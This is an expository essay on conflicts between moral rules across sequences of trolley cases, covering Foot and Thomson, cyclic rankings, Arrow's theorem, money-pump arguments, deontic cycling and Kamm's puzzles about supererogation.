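# Conflicts between moral rules across sequences of trolley cases

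## The trolley cases, three moral rules, and what counts as inconsistency

Trolley cases are thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill some people and someone nearby can save them, but another person would die as a result. Philosophers use the cases to find out which moral rules people rely on when every option ends in a death. A verdict on a case is a judgment that an option is required, permitted, wrong, or morally better than another. Most people can give a reason for their verdict on a single case, but their reasons tend to change over a series of cases. Someone may want to save as many lives as possible in one case, refuse to kill in the next, and spare a child in a third. Philosophers and psychologists have asked whether people can switch between such rules without contradicting themselves.

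### Where the cases come from

The first trolley case appeared in a paper on abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The doctrine holds that one may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at. To examine it, Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. In the second, rioters holding five hostages demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would prevent five. Yet Foot wrote that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of us find the judge's option appalling.

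Judith Jarvis Thomson named this puzzle the trolley problem in 1976 and changed who makes the decision. A driver who does nothing still drives his tram into five people, so he chooses between killing five people and killing one. Thomson therefore had the driver die and a passenger called Frank take over, in a passage quoted in full in *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of course notes. If Frank does nothing, he only lets the five die. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gave the decision to a passer-by standing at the switch. In this version, which became the standard Switch case, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

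In the Footbridge case, the trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes one person into its path. Lillehammer, in the later essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces this case to Thomson's 1976 paper as well. Thomson reported in 1985 that everybody she had asked thought the driver may turn the trolley, and that everybody she had asked thought pushing was wrong. For the bystander, she reported only her "own feeling" that he may turn it too. Her reports of what others thought came from conversations, not a survey.

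### Three rules and the reasons for them

Under the numbers rule, an agent must choose the option in which fewer people die. If one death is bad, five are worse, and nobody's life counts for more than anybody else's. Foot applied this reasoning to the tram driver, who will injure somebody whatever he does and so should do the least injury he can. She also applied it to a hospital with a scarce drug, where one patient needs the whole supply and five others need a fifth of it each. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed about the drug in a reply to Foot's essay. She argued that a doctor who gives the full dose to the one patient wrongs nobody, since the doctor didn't owe the drug to any of the five and it wasn't wasted. Anscombe accepted that the larger number is a good reason to save the five, but she denied that a doctor who ignores it acts badly. On her view, an agent may follow the numbers rule but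 is not required to.

Under the youth rule, the agent should spare the younger person where someone must die. One argument for the rule is that the younger person stands to lose more years of life. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live to 85 would lose 75 years, while an eighty-year-old who would otherwise live to 90 would lose 10. Another is the bioethicist John Harris's "fair innings" argument, which gives priority to people who have not yet lived for a reasonable span. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, puts Harris's original figure for this span at around 70 years and suggests that it might now be 80.

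These arguments usually agree, but not always. If the younger person has an illness that leaves her no more time than the elder has, the count of years no longer favours her, though she has still missed her fair innings. *QALYs and ageism* (2000), a paper on priorities in health care, examines several principles that would save a younger patient even when she stands to gain no more than the older one. Davies (2015), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, discusses one that gives priority to whoever has lived less so far. It ranks a patient of twenty ahead of one of forty, whereas both fall short of a fair innings set at 70. In *Healthcare Priorities*, Davies also separates two claims that writers tend to run together, that the old should have low priority and that the young should have high priority. If a child is on one track and a forty-year-old on the other, only the claim about the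 young guides the bystander.

This literature is about allocating treatment, where a doctor who helps one patient fails to help another. Turning a trolley onto an old man, however, kills him, so an argument for treating the young first is not enough by itself to justify applying the youth rule to trolley cases.

The active-harm rule says that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that harming someone as a means is harder still to justify. The first part was Foot's answer to her puzzle. She distinguished a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to aid them, and held that the negative duty is generally stricter. She thought there was surely something wrong with most of us for letting strangers in distant countries starve, but that sending them poisoned food would be morally different. She also held that a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children.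 Her distinction separates the driver, who must choose between injuring some people and injuring others, from the judge, who must choose between injuring someone and failing to aid others.

Thomson considered a simple test for the part about means. An agent uses one person to save five only if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just before the agent began. The bystander could still turn the trolley and save everyone if the workman vanished from the side track, whereas nothing would stop the trolley without the man on the footbridge. Many people find it especially objectionable to treat someone's body as equipment for a rescue he never agreed to, and the test picks out those cases fairly well.

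The distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect does not pick out all the cases that people judge wrong. Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient in another room. The sixth death is only a side effect, but making the gas still seemed wrong to her, so she gave the distinction a minor role. Thomson argued that the distinction also counts against acts that seem permissible. In her loop variant, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one man on it will stop the trolley. The agent now needs him there, just as a surgeon needs an organ donor, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She proposed instead that an agent may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means of redirecting it do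 not themselves infringe the victim's rights. Throwing a switch infringes nobody's rights, while toppling a man off a footbridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She conceded that it was not clear to her why morality should contain exactly this exemption.

Philosophers classify moral theories partly by how they treat the active-harm rule. Consequentialism is the view that only the value of outcomes determines what is right. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better outcome. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, takes the deontologist's minimal commitment to be that there is some way of harming a person that a greater but comparable benefit to others cannot justify. Deontologists may disagree about which kind of harm this is, and about whether a vastly greater benefit would justify it. Consequentialists deny that there is any such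 harm, but they need not accept the numbers rule. A consequentialist who measures outcomes in years of life will often favor the youth rule when the two conflict.

### One sequence of three cases

Suppose a woman judges three cases in a row, and everyone in the first two is about forty. In the first, she would turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. In the second, she would not push one person off a footbridge to save five. In the third, a trolley is heading for a child, and she would turn it onto a side track where there are two people aged eighty.

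| Case | Numbers rule | Active-harm rule | Youth rule | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley from five onto one | Turn | Do not turn | Tie | Turn |
| Push one to save five | Push | Do not push | Tie | Do not push |
| Turn the trolley from one child onto two people aged eighty | Do not turn | Do not turn | Turn | Turn |

In the Switch case, the active-harm rule already counts against turning the trolley, since a bystander who turns it kills someone rather than letting people die, but she decides that the numbers outweigh this. In the footbridge case, she decides that the same numbers don't justify killing the one person, because that person would die as a means. In the case with the child, she goes against both of the rules she has just used, because she kills when she could have let someone die, and two people die instead of one.

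### When different verdicts are inconsistent

Nothing in the table is inconsistent yet, because the cases differ and a morally relevant difference can justify a different verdict. Foot wrote of her original pair of cases that "it is not inconsistent of us" to tell the driver to steer and forbid the judge to kill. The woman's verdicts become inconsistent if there is no principle that we can state that determines when each rule applies.

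One simple principle of this kind is a strict priority order, which ranks the rules and uses a lower rule only when the options tie under every higher one. No strict order of her three rules yields her three verdicts. If the numbers rule comes first, she must push. If the active-harm rule comes first, she cannot turn the trolley from five onto one. If the youth rule comes first, the options tie in the first two cases, so the second rule decides both, with the same result as if it had come first.

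She can make her verdicts consistent by splitting the active-harm rule into its two parts and ranking the rules in this order: never harm someone as a means, spare the younger, save the greater number, and allow harm rather than do it. All three verdicts then follow. But the same ranking would have her turn the trolley from one child onto a hundred people aged eighty, or from a woman of forty onto five people of forty-one. If she refuses, she has to revise her principle or give up a verdict. She might instead decide to turn a threat whenever this reduces the total years of life lost, but never to use a person as a means. On the life expectancies above, the child would lose 75 years and the two eighty-year-olds would lose 20 between them, so she turns the trolley. She would also turn it onto seven eighty-year-olds, who would lose 70 years in total, but not onto eight, who would lose 80. Some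 people will dislike that result, but she has committed to a principle that others can use to check her next verdict.

A principle must rest on a difference that matters morally, not merely fit the verdicts, since anyone can write out a list of past judgments and call it a principle. People disagree about which differences matter. In 1976 Thomson proposed that it matters whether the agent does something to the threat or to a person. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* raises the obvious objection that this difference is ethically irrelevant. A reader who agrees, and who sees no other relevant difference, will find the usual pair of verdicts on Switch and Footbridge arbitrary.

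However, failing to state a principle on the spot proves little, since philosophers have worked on this pair of verdicts for decades without settling on a principle. Thomson eventually revised one of the verdicts instead. Lillehammer recounts that she came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on her change of mind, argues that her later position is mistaken.

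### Rules that conflict without contradicting each other

In the child's case, the youth rule requires the woman to turn the trolley and the numbers rule forbids it. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a conflict of this kind does not show that the rules themselves are inconsistent. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell 1988) quotes her definition, on which a set of rules is consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable" in all the circumstances of that world. For example, a teacher may be unable both to keep a promise to meet a student and to help the victim of an accident. These duties are consistent because he could have met both if the accident had not happened. An inconsistent set would be one that nobody could obey in any circumstances, such as "tell someone the truth every day" together with "never tell anyone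 anything".

By this standard the three trolley rules are consistent, because in a world where saving one person never results in another's death, an agent could follow all of them all her life. McConnell accepts the definition but doubts that it gives people what they wanted from consistency. His example is a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. It doesn't help her to know that clients in some other possible world never lie under oath. She lacks a theory that is "uniquely action-guiding", one that recommends an action without also recommending something incompatible with it. The woman at the switch lacks one too, as long as she has three rules and no account of how they combine. Marcus's argument shows that her rules don't contradict each other, but leaves open whether her verdicts make sense together.

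### Three senses of "sequence"

A sequence of trolley cases may consist of independent cases, with different people on the tracks each time and nothing carried over from one case to the next. The woman's three verdicts form such a sequence, and any inconsistency lies in her judgments alone. Transitivity requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A cycle, which ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, violates it. Menu dependence occurs when adding or removing a third option changes the verdict between the other two. An order effect occurs when the verdict on a case changes with the cases the person judged before it.

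A sequence can also be a series of acts by one agent in one situation, where the effects add up. In Huemer's paradox, an agent turns two dials one after the other. Deontology seems to forbid each turn, although the two together leave everyone affected better off. The difficulty here is how the verdict on the whole sequence should relate to the verdicts on the individual acts.

Finally, the same people may face the same kind of choice repeatedly. For example, six workers might return to the tracks every morning without knowing which of them will be alone on the side track that day. Each has an interest in how the bystander acts over the whole year, and judging a single morning on its own leaves out that interest.

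## How three moral rules can rank three options in a circle

A person's moral rules can each rank her options consistently and still produce a cycle when she combines them. Suppose a trolley is heading for three 50-year-olds, and a bystander has three options. In option A, she turns the trolley onto a side track, where it kills a 10-year-old. In option B, she pushes two 80-year-olds into its path, and their bodies stop it. In option C, she does nothing, and the three 50-year-olds die.

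| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers rule | A | B | C | One death, then two, then three |
| Youth rule | B | C | A | The dead are aged 80, then 50, then 10 |
| Active-harm rule | C | A | B | She lets people die, then kills as a side effect, then kills as a means |

No two rules put the same option in the same place, so she needs a way to combine them. She might compare the options two at a time and prefer the one that most of her rules rank higher. A then beats B on the numbers rule and the active-harm rule, and B beats C on the numbers rule and the youth rule. But C beats A on the youth rule and the active-harm rule. Whichever option she picks, two of her three rules rank another one above it.

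### Rules in the place of voters

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in elections in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates his paradox with three voters who rank three alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, the same rankings as in the table. Every voter has a coherent ranking and a clear favourite, yet one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the group has no favourite. The bystander is in the same position as the group, with rules in place of voters. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted that one person's preferences would form a circle when they rested on numerous criteria.

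If three rules each rank three options without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. A small change to a case can also remove a cycle. If the three people in option C were aged 85 instead of 50, the youth rule would rank C first, and C would beat both of the other options by two rules to one. A bystander could therefore follow the majority of her rules for a long time before she met a case that produced a cycle.

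Replacing majority voting with some other procedure doesn't automatically help. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, once there are three or more options, no procedure for combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces an ordering, never a cycle.
- It ranks one option above another whenever every voter does.
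- Its verdict on two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

If the voters are moral rules, one solution is to drop the last condition and let one rule prevail whenever it has a preference, as the top rule does in a strict priority order. Another is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow refused to do this for people because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A bystander has less reason to refuse, since all three rules are her own. She may be able to say how many extra deaths she would accept to spare a child. Under the majority method, the numbers rule gets one vote whether the options differ by one death or by a hundred.

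### A threshold between two rules

Two rules are enough for a cycle if the bystander switches between them at a threshold. Suppose she follows the numbers rule when the options differ by two or more deaths, and the youth rule otherwise. This sounds reasonable, since someone might accept one extra death to spare a child, but not several. Let X be the death of one person aged 10, Y the deaths of two people aged 40, and Z the deaths of three people aged 70.

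| Pair | Difference in deaths | Rule she follows | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | One | Youth rule | Y |
| Y and Z | One | Youth rule | Z |
| X and Z | Two | Numbers rule | X |

So Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z.

The structure comes from psychology. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the brighter of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. With three suitably spaced applicants, these choices form a cycle. Tversky credited essentially the same example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). The employer ignores small differences because they may be measurement errors, and a bystander who can't see clearly whether two or three people are on a distant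 track could ignore the difference for the same reason. If she can count them exactly, she needs a moral reason to ignore a difference of one death.

Tversky also tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles that ranged from 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00 to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. He selected eight of 18 students because their early choices suggested a threshold, and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight made circular choices in the direction he had predicted, and five of those six departed from transitivity to a statistically significant degree. In a second experiment, students chose between applicants to a college. When one student was shown his own cycle, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but he called the threshold rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

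In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined these data and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Their criticism concerns how people actually choose. Anyone who applies the threshold rule to X, Y and Z will get a cycle, even if few people apply it.

Longer series make the result more striking. Tversky imagined a man who plans to buy a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes and so on, each time thinking the extra cost negligible, until the price reaches $2,593. He then realises that he would rather have the plain car than pay $504 for all the extras. The threshold rule can lead the bystander to a similar reversal. Suppose the options are the death of one child of 10, of two people of 20, of three people of 30, and so on up to eight people of 80. She judges each option better than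 the one before it, because only one more person dies and the victims are older. But if she compares the first option with the last, she will let the child die to save the eight.

### Acting on a cycle

A cycle is a problem even when the bystander acts only once. If she compares A with B, keeps the winner and compares it with C, she ends up with C. If she begins with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she begins with C and A, she ends up with B. The option she considers last always wins, even though the order has no moral importance.

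The best-known objection to cycles is that an agent who keeps acting on them can pay to end up where he started. Gustafsson (2022) illustrates this in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, so he pays the dean $20 to change the contract. He would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, which is more prestigious for only slightly less money, so he pays another $20. But a full professorship at $5,000 is more prestigious again, for only slightly less money, so he pays $20 more and gets his original contract back. He has lost $60, and the same preferences would lead him to make the same trades again.

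In the trolley version, the swaps harm other people. Suppose the bystander plans to carry out option A but has time to change her mind, and each change of plan means shoving past somebody and bruising his arm. She ranks C above A, so she swaps to C. She ranks B above C, so she swaps to B, and she ranks A above B, so she swaps back to A. The bruises don't change these rankings. The numbers rule and the youth rule depend only on deaths and ages, and under the active-harm rule a bruise matters far less than the difference between killing and letting die, or between killing someone as a side effect and as a means. She judged each swap an improvement, but after three swaps she is back at A with three people injured. None of her rules favours this outcome over A with no injuries, and the active-harm rule counts against it.

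This version assumes that she swaps whenever she judges the other option better. If she thought C was better than A but A was also permissible, she could keep to A without doing anything wrong by her own standards. The argument would then show only that her verdicts allow her to injure three people for nothing, not that they require it.

### Foreseeing the series

If she knows that all three swaps are coming, she can also work out what she would do at the last one and reason back from there, which decision theorists call backward induction. At the third swap she would give up B for A. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A and three injuries, while refusing it means keeping C with one injury, which she prefers. So she makes the first swap and refuses the second. She has injured one person and ends up with an option she ranks above the one she started with.

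An agent who looks ahead can avoid this series, but *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that works even against her, provided that the exploiter is persistent. It also compares the case with a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and discusses whether anyone open to exploitation must be irrational. Gustafsson builds a version in which the exploiter repeats offers the agent has refused, but notes as a weakness that the reasoning assumes she would still trust her future judgement after making an irrational choice.

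*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption by using a series in which every choice that backward induction recommends would end the series at once. In a trolley version, the bystander plans A and can lock the switch in place immediately, but she has to bruise one person to reach the lock. If she doesn't, she will get one chance to commit to B and, if she passes that up, one chance to commit to C. If she passes up all three chances, she carries out A and nobody is bruised.

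At the last chance she would take C, because she ranks it above A. At the chance before that, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start she is choosing between A with a bruise and B, and she prefers A with the bruise. In this series, looking ahead leads her to injure somebody to secure A, which she could have had by leaving the lock alone and refusing both later offers.

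### Sticking to a plan

If the bystander decided at the outset to carry out A and kept to her decision, no series of offers could make her switch to another option. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how it might work and rejects each as a reply to the money-pump argument.

On the simplest account, the agent follows her plan even when she would prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for her to act against the preference she has when she chooses, if that preference already reflects everything she cares about. The objection is at least as strong when the preference is a moral judgment. At the last chance in the series with the lock, a resolute bystander kills a child only because she decided to earlier, even though she believes it would be better to let three 50-year-olds die.

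On another account, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer ranks C above A. This protects her, but Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded. She might instead keep her preferences and also care about sticking to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because whatever the plan was meant to protect may already be lost when the time comes to carry it out. A moral agent can answer this better than a trader can, because she may reasonably mind having bruised people for nothing, while a trader has no similar reason to mind money already spent. However, her concern about past injuries gives her no basis for choosing a plan in the first place, and neither does her ranking, since it places another option above each of A, B and C. She has to pick a plan arbitrarily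 and then stick to it.

### Why a single score cannot cycle

Cycles are impossible for anyone who reads her verdicts off one fixed numerical scale. Give each option a score *s*, and let one option rank above another only when its score is higher. The proof takes two lines:

1. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then *s*(A) > *s*(B) and *s*(B) > *s*(C).
2. So *s*(A) > *s*(C), and C cannot rank above A.

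As Tversky noted, the method of scoring doesn't matter as long as each option keeps the same score in every comparison. Each of the bystander's three rules meets this condition by itself, because she can score options by the number of deaths, the age of the dead, or how directly she causes the deaths. The circle therefore comes from how she combines the rules.

Both of her methods compare options one dimension at a time. Tversky studied a general form of this procedure, in which *x* ranks above *y* whenever

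φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + φ₃(d₃) > 0.

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences between the two options on each dimension, and the functions φ determine how much a difference counts, given its size. The majority method is an extreme case, in which every difference counts as plus one or minus one regardless of size. The threshold rule is another, in which a difference of one death counts as zero.

Tversky proved that, with three or more dimensions and continuous, increasing functions, this procedure avoids cycles only if each function multiplies the difference by a fixed weight. The amount the agent counts for going from one death to two, plus the amount for going from two to three, must equal the amount for going from one to three. The threshold rule breaks this requirement because two steps that each count for nothing add up to one that decides the ranking. With fixed weights, the sum splits into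 a total for *x* and a total for *y*, so each option has its own score and the proof above applies.

Tversky nevertheless doubted that people whose preferences form a cycle are necessarily irrational. Comparing deaths with deaths and ages with ages is easier than working out a total for each option, and the easier method may come close to a person's considered preferences in most cases. He had designed his gambles to find cases where the approximation fails, and philosophers likewise design trolley cases to bring rules into conflict. On this view, a cycle among A, B and C is poor evidence that the bystander's method would be unreliable in other cases. Gustafsson would reject this defence, because he holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations she happens to meet.

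## Whether ordinary morality itself contains such circles

The bystander's cycles came from how she combined her three rules, either counting them like votes or ignoring small differences in deaths. She could give up both methods and keep her verdicts on familiar cases. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, Tim Willenken (2012) argued that those verdicts themselves lead to cycles. He claimed that a range of very plausible moral principles give a person stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. He called this deontic cycling ("deontic" means "concerning duty") and held that almost anything recognisable as commonsense morality leads to it.

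### A mother and two trolleys

An invented trolley case shows how ordinary principles could have this result. Two trolleys are out of control, one heading for a woman's young daughter and the other for five strangers. A workman is standing on a siding. The woman has time to pull only one of two levers. Each lever would send a different trolley onto the siding, where it would kill the workman.

| What she does | Who dies | Who survives |
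|---|---|---|
| Saves her daughter | The workman and the five | Her daughter |
| Does nothing | Her daughter and the five | The workman |
| Saves the five | The workman and her daughter | The five |

The five die whether she does nothing or saves her daughter, so the choice between these two options is whether to kill a stranger to save her own child. Most people feel tempted to do this, but commonsense morality forbids it, which gives her stronger reason to do nothing.

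Her daughter dies whether she saves the five or does nothing. The choice between these two options is the same as in the Switch case, and she has stronger reason to turn the trolley from five people onto one.

When the mother compares saving her daughter with saving the five strangers, the workman dies either way. Parents have special duties to their children, and on the ordinary view a mother who let her daughter drown to save five strangers would have failed her child. She therefore has stronger reason to save her daughter.

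So doing nothing beats saving her daughter, saving the five beats doing nothing, and saving her daughter beats saving the five. Nobody had to count rules to get this result. Each verdict takes account of everything at stake in the pair, but one consideration drops out each time because it is the same on both sides. Let *k* be the weight of the reason not to kill the workman, *d* the weight of the reason to save her daughter, and *f* the weight of the reason to save the five. The three verdicts then require

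*k* > *d*, *f* > *k*, and *d* > *f*.

The first two inequalities imply that *f* > *d*, which contradicts the third. No fixed weights will give her all three verdicts.

She can escape the cycle by giving up one of them. Thomson's later view, that the bystander may not turn the trolley at all, removes *f* > *k*. Many people would say only that the bystander may turn it, not that she has stronger reason to, and this weaker version of the usual view also removes *f* > *k*. But the case doesn't depend on the number five. If it takes fifty lives to justify killing one person, fifty strangers can stand on the track, and the cycle returns if the mother should still put her daughter before them. If she also refuses to kill a stranger to save her daughter, she can rule out the cycle for good only by accepting that any number of strangers large enough to justify killing one person also outweighs her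 own child, which many parents would reject.

### Ranking outcomes from the agent's standpoint

One of Willenken's two conclusions concerns an ambitious defence of consequentialism. As Suikkanen explains in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, consequentialists rank a person's options by how good their consequences are and use the ranking to decide what she must or may do. Classical utilitarians rank by total happiness alone, so they would have a father break a promise to play with his children whenever he could do more good at a local charity. More flexible consequentialists can count keeping the promise as part of what makes an outcome good. The philosopher James Dreier concluded that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, under which the same acts are required, permitted and forbidden.

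A single ranking of outcomes for everybody can't reproduce commonsense morality. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, describes a case in which John and Mary will each commit a murder if the other doesn't. Commonsense morality tells each of them not to murder. But suppose that each must instead bring about the better outcome on a shared ranking. The only possible outcomes are that Mary murders or that John does. If one of these is better, the person who murders in it is obliged to do so. If they are equally good, neither person is obliged to refrain.

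Consequentialists who want to match commonsense morality therefore give each person a separate ranking. In Mary's ranking, the outcome in which she murders comes below the one in which John does, and in John's ranking the order is reversed. These rankings are called agent-centred, and they can also reflect a mother's special concern for her own child.

Deontic cycling is a problem even for agent-centred rankings. In the case of the two trolleys, one agent chooses at one moment. She may give any weight she likes to her daughter's life and to being the one who kills the workman, but her ranking must still put the three outcomes in some order. Nair counts transitivity among the standard logical assumptions about what "better" means, so the agent's ranking can match any two of her verdicts but not all three. A consequentialist could drop transitivity, but then every outcome in the case would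 be worse than some other, and there would be no best outcome for the agent to bring about.

Willenken also concludes that if deontic cycles exist, we must give up either commonsense morality or the view that the balance of a person's reasons cannot run in a circle. That view of rationality is very plausible, and the trades that return an agent to where she started, but worse off, help show why. Giving it up means accepting that the mother will act against a stronger reason whatever she does, through no fault of her own. Anyone who gives up commonsense morality instead has to say which of the three verdicts is false, and has to do the same in many other cases if Willenken is right about how widespread the cycles are.

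### Whether the cycle depends on how the case is described

Two replies accept that the verdicts are plausible but deny that they form a cycle. According to *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012), also published in *Ethics*, the cycles appear only because Willenken individuates actions in an idiosyncratic way. Individuating actions means deciding what counts as a single action and when two descriptions refer to the same one. On traditional methods, the apparent cycle disappears, and consequentialists may again hope to match commonsense morality.

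This kind of reply helps with the two trolleys only if one of the three actions, most likely "saving her daughter", is a different action in each comparison. It could be described as killing a stranger for the sake of one's child when the alternative is doing nothing, and as preferring one's child to other people when the alternative is saving the five. If these are different actions, then the action ranked below doing nothing is not the one ranked above saving the five, and the verdicts no longer form a circle.

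However, she pulls the same lever in both comparisons, and the same people live and die. If one pull of a lever counts as one action however we describe it, the case contains three actions and the cycle remains. The reply works here only if the same pull counts as a different action when the alternative is different. But anyone with cyclic preferences could use the same defence. The professor who paid to trade his way back to his original contract could claim that a post becomes a different post when he compares it with a more prestigious one instead of a better-paid one. Transitivity would then rule out nothing. To avoid this, a defender of the reply has to give a morally relevant reason why some differences between alternatives change an action and others don't.

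Simkulet (2014) argued instead, in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, that the apparent cycles arise from incompletely described cases. This objection identifies a weakness in the case of the mother. When people agree that a parent should save her own child before five strangers, they probably imagine a rescue that harms nobody, as with the swimmers, but here both rescues kill the workman. The mother judges that saving five lives justifies killing him and that saving her daughter does not. If she could also have left him alone, then saving her daughter kills him without sufficient justification, whereas saving the five does not. Once the case is described this way, it is far less clear that she has stronger reason to save her daughter than the five, and without that verdict there is no cycle.

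A defender of the cycle can reply that the mother was comparing only two options, and that the workman dies in both. If those were really the only two, he could hardly object to her choosing her daughter. This is a fair point, but it means that the verdict in favour of her daughter holds only when doing nothing is impossible. The reply removes the cycle by making the verdict depend on whether a third option is available.

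Simkulet's approach also has to be repeated for each new case. Willenken's claim was about commonsense morality in general, and finding a missing detail in one example doesn't show that other examples have the same problem. But anyone who makes the general claim needs examples that still contain a circle when fully described, and the two-trolley example may not be one.

### Kamm's broken promise

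The philosopher Frances Kamm published a related puzzle in 1985 that needs no verdict as strong as "she has stronger reason to save her daughter". It uses judgments about what is permissible. In the version that Muñoz gives in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, you are on your way to a café, where you have promised to meet a friend, when you come upon a collapsing building with someone trapped inside. You could hold open an escape route for her, but it would cost you both arms. (Kamm's own rescuer gives up a kidney.) Taken in pairs, the options seem to compare as follows:

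- You may do nothing rather than save her, because the sacrifice is so great.
- You may save her rather than keep your promise, because a life matters more than a lunch.
- You may not do nothing rather than keep your promise.

If "you may choose this rather than that" were transitive, the first two judgments would imply that you may skip the lunch and sit on the pavement. The three judgments don't form a cycle in the sense used here, because one option beats the other in only one of the three pairs. When all three options are open, doing nothing is wrong, but you may choose either of the other two. Kamm's verdicts therefore leave you a permissible option, whereas on the mother's verdicts every option is beaten by another.

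*Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem* (Archer 2016) describes a case that prompts three moral judgments, and it is hard to see how all three can be right. Charlie, a student nurse, is on his way to a final exam when he finds an injured woman whose condition is not critical. She would recover more easily if he drove her to hospital at once, but he would miss the exam and have to wait two months to resit it. The first judgment is that he may phone for an ambulance instead. The second is that if he decides to drive her and his car won't start, he may borrow his neighbour's car without permission, because the woman's need outweighs the neighbour's property rights. The third is that if there were no injured woman, he could not take the neighbour's car just to get to the exam.

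Charlie's interest in the exam therefore justifies him in acting against a strong moral reason, the woman's need, but not against a weaker one, his neighbour's rights. One would expect a consideration that justifies acting against a strong reason to justify acting against a weaker one too. As Archer points out, the moral ranking of Charlie's options is transitive. Driving the woman in the borrowed car is better than leaving the car alone, which is better than taking it to the exam. The puzzle is about permissibility, and it arises even for people who have no doubt that "better" is transitive.

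According to Archer, Kamm's explanation is that we assess the acts from different points of view. Each person has a prerogative to pursue her own goals, so she may decline a heroic act. She may also put a heroic act before a duty, because that is best from the standpoint of the overall good. But she may not put her own goals before a duty, since it is important that everybody meets the minimum standards of morality, even at great personal sacrifice. No point of view prevails over both of the others, so there is no reason to expect transitivity. Archer grants that this explanation fits the judgments, but objects that accepting it means giving up hope of a general account of how reasons determine what is permissible. He admits that Kamm may not mind, since she expects moral principles to be intricate.

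### Reasons and prerogatives

Muñoz tries to provide such an account, and wants it to explain both why heroic acts are optional and why it seems wrong to save one person when you could save two with the same sacrifice. He objects that Kamm's and Archer's explanations would permit the smaller rescue. In his account, reasons count in favour of an act and can make it obligatory, while prerogatives can only make an otherwise wrong act permissible. An option is obligatory when the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative.

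A prerogative with one fixed weight would not solve Kamm's puzzle, because if it is heavy enough to justify refusing the rescue, it should also be heavy enough to justify skipping the promised lunch. Muñoz answers that the weight depends on the alternative. You have a prerogative to do nothing rather than lose your arms, but keeping the promise wouldn't harm your arms, so you have no such prerogative against keeping it. To illustrate with invented weights, the reasons for the rescue could have weight 5, those for keeping the promise 3 and those for doing nothing 1, with a prerogative of 10 for any option that spares your arms when the alternative would not.

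| Choice | Reasons | Prerogative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save her or do nothing | 5 against 1 | 10 for doing nothing | Both permissible |
| Save her or keep the promise | 5 against 3 | 10 for keeping the promise | Both permissible |
| Keep the promise or do nothing | 3 against 1 | None | You must keep the promise |

All three of Kamm's judgments follow, although the reasons themselves are in perfect order.

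A variant by Dale Dorsey needs a further explanation. You could beat up a stranger called Roy and take his money, either to buy yourself a car or to save ten lives through a charity. On Dorsey's view, you may buy the car rather than save the ten, and you may rob Roy rather than let the ten die, but you may not rob him for the car. This time you would give up the car by leaving Roy alone, so comparing sacrifices can't explain the verdict. Muñoz instead appeals to the view that our prerogative to pursue our own interests does not extend to violating other people's rights.

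Muñoz is relieved that his account does not lead to cycles, and *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* keeps the principle that there are none. If one option is obligatory in a choice between two, the reasons for it must be weightier, because a prerogative can only favor the alternative. If the weights of reasons are fixed, a cycle would therefore require the reasons for an option to be weightier than themselves, which is impossible.

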